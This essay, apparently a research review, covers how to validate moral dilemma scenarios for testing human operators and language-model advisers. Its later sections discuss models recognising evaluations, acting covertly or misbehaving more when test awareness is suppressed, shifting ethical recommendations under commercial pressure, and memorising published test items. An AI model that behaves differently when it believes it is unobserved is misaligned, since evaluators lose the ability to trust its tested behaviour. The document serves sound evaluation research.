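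Researchers can also test this without relying on what people say, by giving a second group the same case with one side of the conflict removed, perhaps by having a ship about to pick up the crew. If the same proportion choose the heat signal in both versions, the danger to the crew probably had little influence on the decision. But people can notice a conflict, and even respond to it, without giving it the weight they would at work.

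Participants rate believability and moral load after they make the decision. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) led students to believe they could redirect a painful electric shock from five mice to one. The students then rated their doubt and discomfort on seven-point scales and said how sure they had been, from 0% to 100%, that no shock would follow. The last question is especially useful because a participant who saw through the deception did not make the choice the researchers wanted to study. However, the researchers asked it during the debriefing, when they also revealed that there were no shocks. If students learned this before answering, some may have remembered more suspicion than they had felt.

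Such ratings can reveal a problem with one condition, as when participants in the Dutch triage experiment found the fully automated ward less believable than the other assisted versions. They are less useful for identifying the cause, because someone who feels uncomfortable may be struggling with a moral choice, a confusing screen or a shortage of time.

Interviews about participants' reasons are the slowest check, so they make most sense after the other checks have removed the obvious faults. They can reveal that people reached the same decision through different reasoning, or relied on something the researcher never meant to include, but not reasons that people don't know they have or prefer not to mention.

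### What people said about sharing out kidneys

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about who should get a donated kidney. Each participant imagined being a community member on a hospital committee designing new allocation rules. The interviewer asked which facts about patients should matter, then presented three pairs of patients and asked the participant to choose between the patients in each pair and explain why. The patients differed in facts such as expected years of life gained, number of dependents, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

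In one pair, Patient A had a dependent and could expect 10 more years of life, while Patient B had no dependents and could expect 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One of them thought the other factors cancelled out and decided by time on the waiting list. Another imagined that 10 years would let A's child grow into a young adult before losing a parent, and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would record the same answer for both, but they would quite possibly disagree about a new patient who had waited longest and had no children.

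Many participants also used facts in ways that a simple scoring formula would miss. One cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Others ignored waiting time unless it reached five to ten years, which is how long patients on dialysis typically survive. A model that gave each additional dependent or year of waiting the same weight would misrepresent how these participants reasoned, even if it predicted many of their choices.

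Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a fact was relevant. One said a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then found themselves using the hours as a sign of quality of life. Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their answers.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that moral judgements are "shaped by the elicitation setup", meaning the way researchers obtain them. This is plausible, since having to give reasons seems to have led some participants to new opinions. But everyone had the same kind of interview, so the four might have changed their minds simply because they were thinking about particular patients for the first time. The researchers also took two of the three pairs from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers over time, so opinions on easier cases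 may well be steadier.

An experiment could test whether asking participants to explain their reasons affects their choices. Half would explain before choosing and half afterwards. If the two groups chose differently, that would show the questions had an effect.

The interviews exposed one problem with the wording. When the researchers asked people to describe their decision strategy, many confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. In the sea-rescue case, people could just as easily confuse "Where would you send the raft?" with "Where should coastguards send the raft?" Researchers should ask the first question to study how operators behave and the second to study what the public wants from coastguards.

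### Looking real and demanding the same judgement

A scenario can seem realistic and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a sea-rescue simulator has convincing waves, radio noise and working drone controls, but the model always recommends whichever of two places has more expected survivors, and displays both numbers. Coastguard officers might rate the simulator as highly believable. But an operator could do well just by comparing the numbers, so the test would not measure how operators decide when the numbers are doubtful.

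To require the same judgement as real work, a scenario has to give operators the considerations, information and options they would have at work, and a comparable reason to care. A realistic appearance matters only as far as it helps to do this. If officers normally decide from a written report, a written report may be a better test than a more impressive-looking simulator.

In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) tested how much presentation matters when people are asked which moral attributes, or considerations, a self-driving car should take into account. One group saw black-and-white diagrams of traffic dilemmas, and another saw colour 3D animations of the same dilemmas. Both groups also read a short description. The dilemmas covered 11 themes, including a pedestrian's age, disability or profession. Each theme had a critical version,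 in which somebody was likely to get hurt, and a non-critical one. In one critical scene, the brakes of an empty car fail as it approaches two pedestrians, one of them a small child.

For each scene, participants rated the relevance of ten attributes from 1 to 5. The attributes included physical harm, vulnerability, social status, the pedestrian's moral responsibility, legality, delay and damage to the car. The last two rows of the table cover the non-critical scene about damage to the car.

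| Measure | Diagrams (103 people) | Animations (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the scenes relevant to decisions by self-driving cars | 62% | 75% |
| Recognised critical scenes as critical | 83% | 81% |
| Recognised non-critical scenes as non-critical | 60% | 50% |
| Agreed that the list of attributes was complete | 50% | 64% |
| Relevance of physical harm | 2.66 | 3.38 |
| Relevance of damage to the car | 3.81 | 3.11 |

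The last two rows switch order. People rated damage to the car as more important than harm to people when they saw diagrams, but less important when they saw animations. A developer who used these ratings to set a car's priorities would get different priorities depending on which format the participants saw.

Gros and colleagues see the results as evidence that animations make people more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with reducing overall harm. In the relevant scenes, people who saw animations also gave higher ratings to vulnerability, social status and, in critical scenes, the pedestrian's moral responsibility. But blaming a pedestrian for stepping into the road isn't obviously utilitarian. Keswani and colleagues point out that judging patients by their past conduct fits a utilitarian view less well than predicting how they will behave. The ratings for damage to the car are also less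 consistent than they appear. In critical scenes, the average was slightly higher with animations (2.34) than with diagrams (2.01), though Gros and colleagues don't list this difference as significant.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the results is that participants misread the animations. They identified non-critical animations as non-critical in only half of their answers. If a moving car looks more dangerous than a drawn one, people will rate physical harm as more relevant even if their values haven't changed, because they are judging a different situation. The animations scored better on relevance but worse on this comprehension test, so a researcher who had asked only about relevance would have chosen the format that people misread more often.

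The comparison has other weaknesses. Gros and colleagues recruited the two groups about a year apart instead of assigning people to them at random. Most participants were students, but 32 people in the animation group had a master's degree, compared with 15 in the diagram group. The two formats also differed in colour, movement, depth and background detail, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which of these made the difference. When testing the difference in relevance, they treated 4,285 answers from 204 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

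The study is also weaker evidence about which attributes people would name for themselves, because participants mostly rated the ten on the list, though they could add their own. Eight people in each group proposed a relevant new attribute, and both groups mentioned environmental damage and sustainability. The animations produced proportionally more suggestions only among the people who had called the list incomplete.

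Virtual reality raises the same problem more sharply. *Would you do it* (Niforatos, Palma and colleagues, 2020) gave 60 people moral dilemmas on paper and in a headset. Half dealt with a runaway trolley and half with a captured bomber. In virtual reality, people made more utilitarian choices and showed stronger biases, such as sparing the young and seeking retribution. The researchers suggest that such data could be used to train AI systems because they are closer to real life. That may be true, but a difference between paper and headset can't establish it, since neither involves a real decision. A headset might bring out the reactions people would have in a real emergency, or reactions they learned from video games.

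### Who may play the operator

Even a well-designed scenario can mislead if the participants don't represent the people who do the real work. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested whether future officers rely on advice in the same way as the public. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point completed an online task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To make the groups similar, they selected members of the public who had attended university and were no older than 25.

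Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten timed rounds. In each, they made a first identification and then, in eight of the nine conditions, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which they could follow or ignore. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and its recommendation was right or wrong at random.

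The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the AI's answer:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

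Cadets were therefore less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. Neither group responded very differently to an AI than to a human analyst.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but say they can't prove it. The practice scores suggest another explanation. Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so many members of the public may not have understood the task or may not have been trying. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, although five practice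 rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, in the proportion of women (28% of cadets, 57% of the public) and in how familiar AI had become by the time they took part.

The finding that both groups rejected right advice equally often is probably an artefact. The groups rejected right advice in 44% or 45% of all trials, but the AI was right in only about half of them, so people would have had to reject about nine in ten of its right answers. The researchers probably counted everyone who kept a first answer, including people who had already agreed with the AI. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals are too high for that. The article reports 516 trials, close to the 524 or so we would expect from 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of nine conditions if trials in which the AI agreed were included.

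If so, the study doesn't show whether cadets and the public are equally reluctant to take good advice. But the difference between them in following bad advice may be larger than it looks, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and cadets probably gave more right first answers.

The task has a factual right answer, since the aircraft either belongs to the adversary or doesn't. It therefore tests how operators rely on advice, which is part of their work, but not how they decide the ethical question of whether to shoot. A cadet who can check an AI's answer against the shape of an aircraft's tail may have no such way to check a recommendation about acceptable civilian casualties. Training that helps people check aircraft identifications might even make them overconfident about judging ethical recommendations.

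Who can play the operator therefore depends on the claim being tested. Students are suitable for testing whether a screen is confusing or whether anyone notices the recommendation, because a display that confuses them will probably cause professionals some trouble too. Members of the public are the right participants for a study of what the public thinks is fair. But testing a claim about how professionals make moral decisions requires professionals, since training can change the judgement itself. In the dilemma about civilians seeking shelter in a military camp, for instance, military participants were much more likely than civilian participants to refuse entry.

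Cadets are also substitutes. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the study with sergeants, officers from other services and people later in their careers. An officer who has worked with a faulty system for ten years might spot its errors sooner, or might have stopped looking for them.

When professionals are scarce, researchers can test a large group of laypeople and add a small group of professionals who do the same task at the same time. Comparing the two groups can reveal a large difference, but with so few professionals it can't establish that there is none. With 200 students and 20 officers choosing between two options, the margin of error on the difference is about 23 percentage points.

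### Whether people do what they say they would

Even well-chosen participants can behave differently when the consequences are real. Bostyn and colleagues tested this with 192 students, who each entered a room with two cages connected to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

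The students who only read about the mice were twice as likely to spare the single mouse and let the other five receive the shock. Before the experiment, both groups had judged ten hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers did not significantly predict what students did with the real mice, but they predicted aspects of how students thought and felt about the decision. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas are useful for studying moral thinking but have little value for predicting behaviour.

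The first result is more convincing than the second. In a commentary on the analysis, Evans (2019) reports how well answers to the dilemmas predicted the decision about the mice. A greater willingness to sacrifice one for many went with higher odds of pressing the button in both versions, with an odds ratio of 2.14 in the hypothetical version (p = 0.030) and 1.35 in the real one (p = 0.406). Only the first ratio is statistically significant, but the difference between the two has a p-value of about 0.36 when calculated from these figures, so it could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with hypothetical answers predicting real behaviour as well as they predict other hypothetical answers.

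The timing also favoured the hypothetical version. Those students answered the question about mice after the dilemmas in the same study, when they could remember their answers and try to be consistent. The others had judged the dilemmas one or two weeks before they came to the laboratory, and this delay may partly explain the weaker prediction. In a reply to the commentaries, Bostyn (2019) still maintained that people react differently to real and hypothetical dilemmas.

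Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, object to the way the experiment used such dilemmas. They consider the contrast between cases the interesting part. People reliably approve of turning a trolley away from five people and towards one, but reliably disapprove of pushing one person off a footbridge to save five. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so researchers can ask what else explains the different judgements. For this purpose, it matters less whether a person's answer predicts what they would do on a real railway.

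Their argument applies directly to decision-support models, because researchers usually want to know how advice changes operators' decisions. Suppose that 40% of operators in a vignette study send the raft to the heat signal without advice and 60% do so with it, while in real rescues the figures are 60% and 80%. Both of the study's percentages are too low, but its estimate that advice adds 20 points is correct. The study might still be useless for predicting what a particular operator will do.

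*Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) provides some evidence that such effects can carry over to real decisions. Some Swiss municipalities had let residents vote in referendums on individual citizenship applications. Before each vote, residents received a short official description of the applicants. The researchers showed similar descriptions of invented applicants to people from the same population, then compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected support in the survey and in the real votes. The survey results came fairly close to the real ones. In the best design, which showed two applicants side by side, the effects differed by about two percentage points on average.

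This is compatible with the mouse experiment because the two studies compared different things. Hainmueller and colleagues tested whether a characteristic has the same average effect in a survey as in a vote. Bostyn and colleagues tested whether the same proportion of people would press a button in a real situation as in a hypothetical one, and whether a person's earlier answers predicted their choice. A survey can estimate average effects well but still get the overall proportion wrong and be a poor guide to what any individual will do.

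The real decisions also differed in how closely a survey could imitate them. Swiss voters read about strangers on paper and then marked a ballot in private, which is nearly what survey respondents do. The students in the laboratory had live animals in front of them, a timer running and an experimenter in the room, and a written vignette cannot reproduce those conditions. Vignettes should therefore be most trustworthy where the real work is also reading a file and making a decision, as it is for some hospital committees, and less trustworthy for a medic under fire.

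Real consequences don't always change decisions in the same direction, which makes them hard to correct for. Facing a real choice made the students more willing to limit the shock to one mouse. But in an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), which Bostyn and colleagues cite, people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

The victims and the type of harm may matter too. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the mouse study changed the victims to mice and the harm to electric shock. Its results may not hold for decisions about people.

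None of these studies involved a decision-support model, so they don't show whether advice affects real moral decisions as much as fictional ones. It could have less influence when operators know they will have to answer for the result, or more if they are anxious to share the blame. Researchers could test this by attaching a modest real consequence to the task. In the sea-rescue study, each decision could send a small donation to one of two rescue charities, with the model recommending one of them. If advice influenced the donation decisions about as much as it influenced decisions about fictional rafts, the raft results would be easier to believe. Records of when working operators accept or overrule a model would be even better evidence, where researchers can get them.

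### Matching the evidence to the claim

A study doesn't need every kind of evidence in this section, only the kind that its conclusion depends on.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Participants faced the intended dilemma | Correct retellings, and unprompted mentions of what counts against each option | Experts' approval of the text |
| People care about a particular fact, such as a patient's age | Decisions that change when only that fact changes, and reasons that mention it | High ratings for a fact on a ready-made list |
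| The result does not depend on the presentation | Random assignment to different formats, with a check that people understood the same facts in each | Higher ratings for realism in one format |
| The model's advice changes decisions | A baseline condition and several scenarios | Agreement between operators and the model |
| Operators catch the model's mistakes | Trials with right and wrong advice, counting only those in which the advice contradicts the operator's first answer | Overall accuracy, or a stated distrust of AI |
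| The advice makes decisions more ethical | A defensible standard for the decisions, such as a law, a guideline or a varied panel of judges | Changed decisions, or greater confidence in them |
| Professionals would respond in the same way | Professionals doing the same task under the same conditions | Students of the same age and education |
| Advice would have the same effect at work | The same comparison with real consequences, or records of real decisions | Ratings of believability and discomfort |
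| A particular operator would make the same choice at work | That person's earlier answers compared with his or her later real decisions | Group averages that match |

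## Testing language-model advisers that may recognise a test

An operator in the sea-rescue study knows that nobody is drowning. A language model advising that operator may receive only the details of the case, but it can often infer that someone invented them. It might then give more careful advice than it would in a real rescue, because someone may be grading the answer, or less careful advice, because nobody can get hurt. In either case, the study would not measure the advice that the coastguard would receive in real rescues.

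Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on that recognition. Recognition would spoil a test of an adviser only if the model acted on it.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported experiments on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. This evidence, like most of what follows, does not come from tests of ethical advice.

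### How often models recognise a test

The most direct way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of three large companies did better than its predecessors. Only ten of the transcripts came from a set of moral-reasoning questions.

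An AUROC of 0.89 doesn't mean that a model recognises 89% of tests. Models also mistake real use for tests. When six models judged real coding sessions, they called the sessions tests in about half of their answers. An adviser could likewise mistake a real emergency for a test.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspect a test when it otherwise would not have, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit. The UK AI Security Institute found that two Claude models could both tell tests from real use when asked, but one raised the subject less often unprompted.

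Researchers can check whether a model's output mentions testing. Such remarks are usually rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), they appeared in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A third method is to examine the model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download, and found in each an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the signal barely predicted which outputs did. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports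 that such signals are stronger in larger models.

However, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that this kind of signal mostly responds to the structured format of test questions. A numbered list of options may trigger it even when the model has not recognised that it is being tested.

More realistic detail may not stop a model from recognising a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, in scenarios designed to tempt models into misconduct, awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. For the sea rescue, this suggests that adding wave heights and call signs would help less than using a request that a coastguard might really send.

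### Whether recognition changes the answers

Some experiments find that recognising a test has a clear effect on a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, also changed models' behaviour on safety tasks by steering their internal test awareness, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

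Other experiments have found that signs of testing have little effect on models' behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one from 2026 in which inserting or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another that compared models' compliance when they seemed to be under observation and when they did not. Only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%.

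The 2026 experiment and the one by OpenAI and Apollo Research both edited written reasoning, so that method alone can't explain why their results differ. Part of the reason may be that the 2026 experiment measured answers, while the other measured covert actions. An ethical adviser mainly gives answers, so the smaller effects in the 2026 experiment may be the better guide, but someone would have to test this on ethical advice.

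If a score counts only the cases where a model both recognised a test and changed its response, evaluators can't tell from it how often the model recognised a test and answered as usual. For example, The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognised the scenario and adjusted its response.

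Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because its outputs referred to being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

### How wording and order change moral answers

A model's advice can also change for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote the posts in several ways without changing the conflict, and four other models judged who was at fault.

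Minor edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the models' ordinary inconsistency, since their verdicts varied on 4–13% of posts when the same text was repeated. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts.

Changing the instructions seemed to matter even more than changing the point of view. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, for example, or moved the instructions to a separate system message, verdicts matched between pairs of formats only 67.6% of the time. But they tested this on a smaller sample balanced across four verdicts, which probably contained more ambiguous cases than the full set, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

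Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied how the answer format affected ten models' judgments of 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked whether a model approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it, so a consistent model should give opposite answers. With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the greater-good option 91 percentage points less often when this meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Of this gap, 70 points came from a preference for the word "no" and 21 from a preference for the option printed last, though some data for this setting were missing.

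Swapping the order of the options would not have revealed all of the bias. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias towards either word, but it still had a 42-point bias towards the affirmative verdict when the options had neutral labels such as A and B. Huang's remedy is to let the model write its decision freely and have a second model classify it. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored.

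People's moral judgements also change with order and wording. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents every pair of situations in both orders, and states that it is unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models.

A changed answer isn't always an error. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models made the same choice in 73–97% of dilemmas when researchers added or removed a description of the consequences. Consequences can be morally relevant, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. Similarly, when *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) framed trolley dilemmas in utilitarian terms, 14 models chose to intervene 82% of the time, which is roughly consistent with that framing. Researchers should therefore decide before the test which changes to a scenario ought to affect the advice.

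### Twenty business decisions under pressure

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, varied the context to find out how far an organisation can move a commercial model away from the values its developer trained into it. The study uses 20 short business scenarios about physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In every scenario, option A serves a business aim and option B fits the developer's values. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. Option A is to continue production and monitor the levels, and option B is to stop and find the source.

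Park matched each scenario to documented cases. The food scenario corresponds to outbreaks linked to the Peanut Corporation of America, Chipotle and Blue Bell, and other scenarios correspond to the Boeing 737 MAX, Enron and the employment status of Uber drivers.

Each model faced every scenario in four versions. One was neutral, and the others added that shareholders were demanding cuts, that bankruptcy was likely within months, or that competitors had already chosen A and were gaining an advantage. The model answered each version 50 times with a single letter. Park counted a reversal when the model chose B in at least half its answers to the neutral version but in less than half under pressure. The two middle columns below show averages across all 20 scenarios, using Park's published results.

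| Model | Chose B, neutral | Chose B, under pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 49% | 41% | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 89% | 81% | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Alignment training is further training that steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Park concludes that it makes a model much less able to shift its recommendation, but the averages don't support this very well. Llama moved by eight or nine percentage points both with and without alignment training. The version without it reversed its recommendation more often mainly because it started near 50%, where a small shift is enough to cause a reversal. A model that picked letters at random would reverse about 44% of the time.

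Park's measure of how hard a reversal should be has the same limitation. If p is the share of neutral answers choosing B, the minimum shift needed is:

κ = ½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

This gives 0.51 for p = 0.90 and 1.61 for p = 0.99. Llama after training reversed less often in scenarios with a higher κ. But κ depends only on the starting share, so this mostly reflects the fact that a larger majority has to shrink more before it reverses. Still, an organisation that acts on the model's most common answer will care whether the majority changes, and the two versions of Llama differ greatly on that measure.

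The commercial models clearly differed. GPT-5 mini reversed in eight of the 20 scenarios under at least one kind of pressure, though never on safety or honesty. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed only once, on whether to make long-term contractors employees when bankruptcy was near.

Telling the trained Llama that competitors had chosen A was meant to push it towards A, but raised its average support for B from 89% to 96%. Counting this version as pressure towards A makes the model look more rigid than it was under the other two pressures.

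B was also always the second option, and Park reports no test with the order reversed. Given Huang's results, some of the support for B could come from a preference for its letter or position. The untrained Llama chose B about half the time, which is evidence against a strong preference of this kind in that version, but further training could have introduced one.

The documented cases make the scenarios more credible, but many are scandals in which a choice like A ended badly. The models were almost certainly trained on accounts of them, and the outcomes make B look better in hindsight. Including cases where caution led to the bad outcome would make the test fairer. Some of the scenarios are also one-sided. In one, option A is to sell elderly customers more add-ons they don't need, and an adviser that resists this under pressure is probably working as it should.

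In a second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. The training mostly changed which group came first, since the rankings were about as far from equal treatment as before.

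### When a scenario has been published

Developers train language models on collections of web text, which can include articles, their appendices, shared datasets and discussions of famous dilemmas. Park prints all 20 scenarios in full, and 19 of Huang's 20 dilemmas keep their earlier published wording. This lets other researchers repeat the work, but future models may have been trained on the test scenarios.

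If the dataset includes labelled answers, as the Medical Triage Alignment dataset does, a model could get a high alignment score by remembering the labels. If there is no answer key, it may repeat the most common opinion from discussions of the dilemma. Familiar text may also reveal that the case is a test. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025 to reduce overlap with training data, but this protection weakens as developers train new models on later text.

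New variants avoid the familiar wording, but they help only if they keep the same ethical conflict. The sea rescue could become an avalanche rescue, with one helicopter, four climbers visible on a ledge, and a 60% chance that a faint radio signal comes from ten people under the snow. The expected numbers saved are still four and six, and saving the larger expected number still means leaving people the team can see for others who may not be there. If the ten had ignored a sign closing the slope, the variant would add a question of blame. A model that then recommended saving the climbers might be responding to the blame, and the researcher could mistake a reasonable distinction for inconsistency.

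### A procedure for testing the adviser

1. Write at least two versions of each scenario, with the same conflict and different surface detail. Ask people who haven't seen the other version to say what counts against each option, and discard pairs that get different answers.
2. Put the question as an operator would. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) treats "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" as separate measures, and an adviser's recommendation may differ from both.
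3. Run each version many times, in a new conversation each time, and reverse the order of the options in half the runs. Compare the difference between versions with the variation within each version. Fifty runs of one text still count as one scenario.
4. Measure recognition separately. After saving the advice, show the transcript to the same model in a new conversation and ask whether it came from a test, mixing in real requests to see how often it raises false alarms. Then run the scenario again with a statement that it is a test, and compare the advice.
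5. Hold some scenarios back. Don't publish them while they are in use, and check whether the model's provider may keep or train on what researchers send. If advice is much more consistent on published scenarios than on held-back ones of similar difficulty, the model may be remembering them.
6. Compare the model's advice alone, operators' decisions alone, and the decisions of operators who have the advice.

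The last comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose the model recommends following the uncertain signal in 90% of sea-rescue runs but only 60% of avalanche runs. If operators using the model follow the signal in 70% and 68% of those runs respectively, the model's inconsistency has little effect on the final decisions. If they follow it in 85% and 58%, the inconsistency does affect the decisions, and the operators are not correcting it.

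A model's moral leaning is a poor predictor of how much it will change people's views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a model with a rule-based moral outlook and one with a utilitarian outlook each strengthened the matching inclination in participants, but only the rule-based model's effect extended to their views on public policies.

For the joint test, the researcher must also choose between saved and live advice. Saved advice gives every operator the same recommendation, which makes their decisions easier to compare. Live advice is closer to real use, but if the model recommends the signal in 80% of runs, about eight of 40 operators will see the opposite recommendation. Operators who can type their own questions may also reveal to the model that it is being tested by writing "in this scenario", so the researcher should check the transcripts for such phrases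 before comparing the advice with the model's advice when tested alone.
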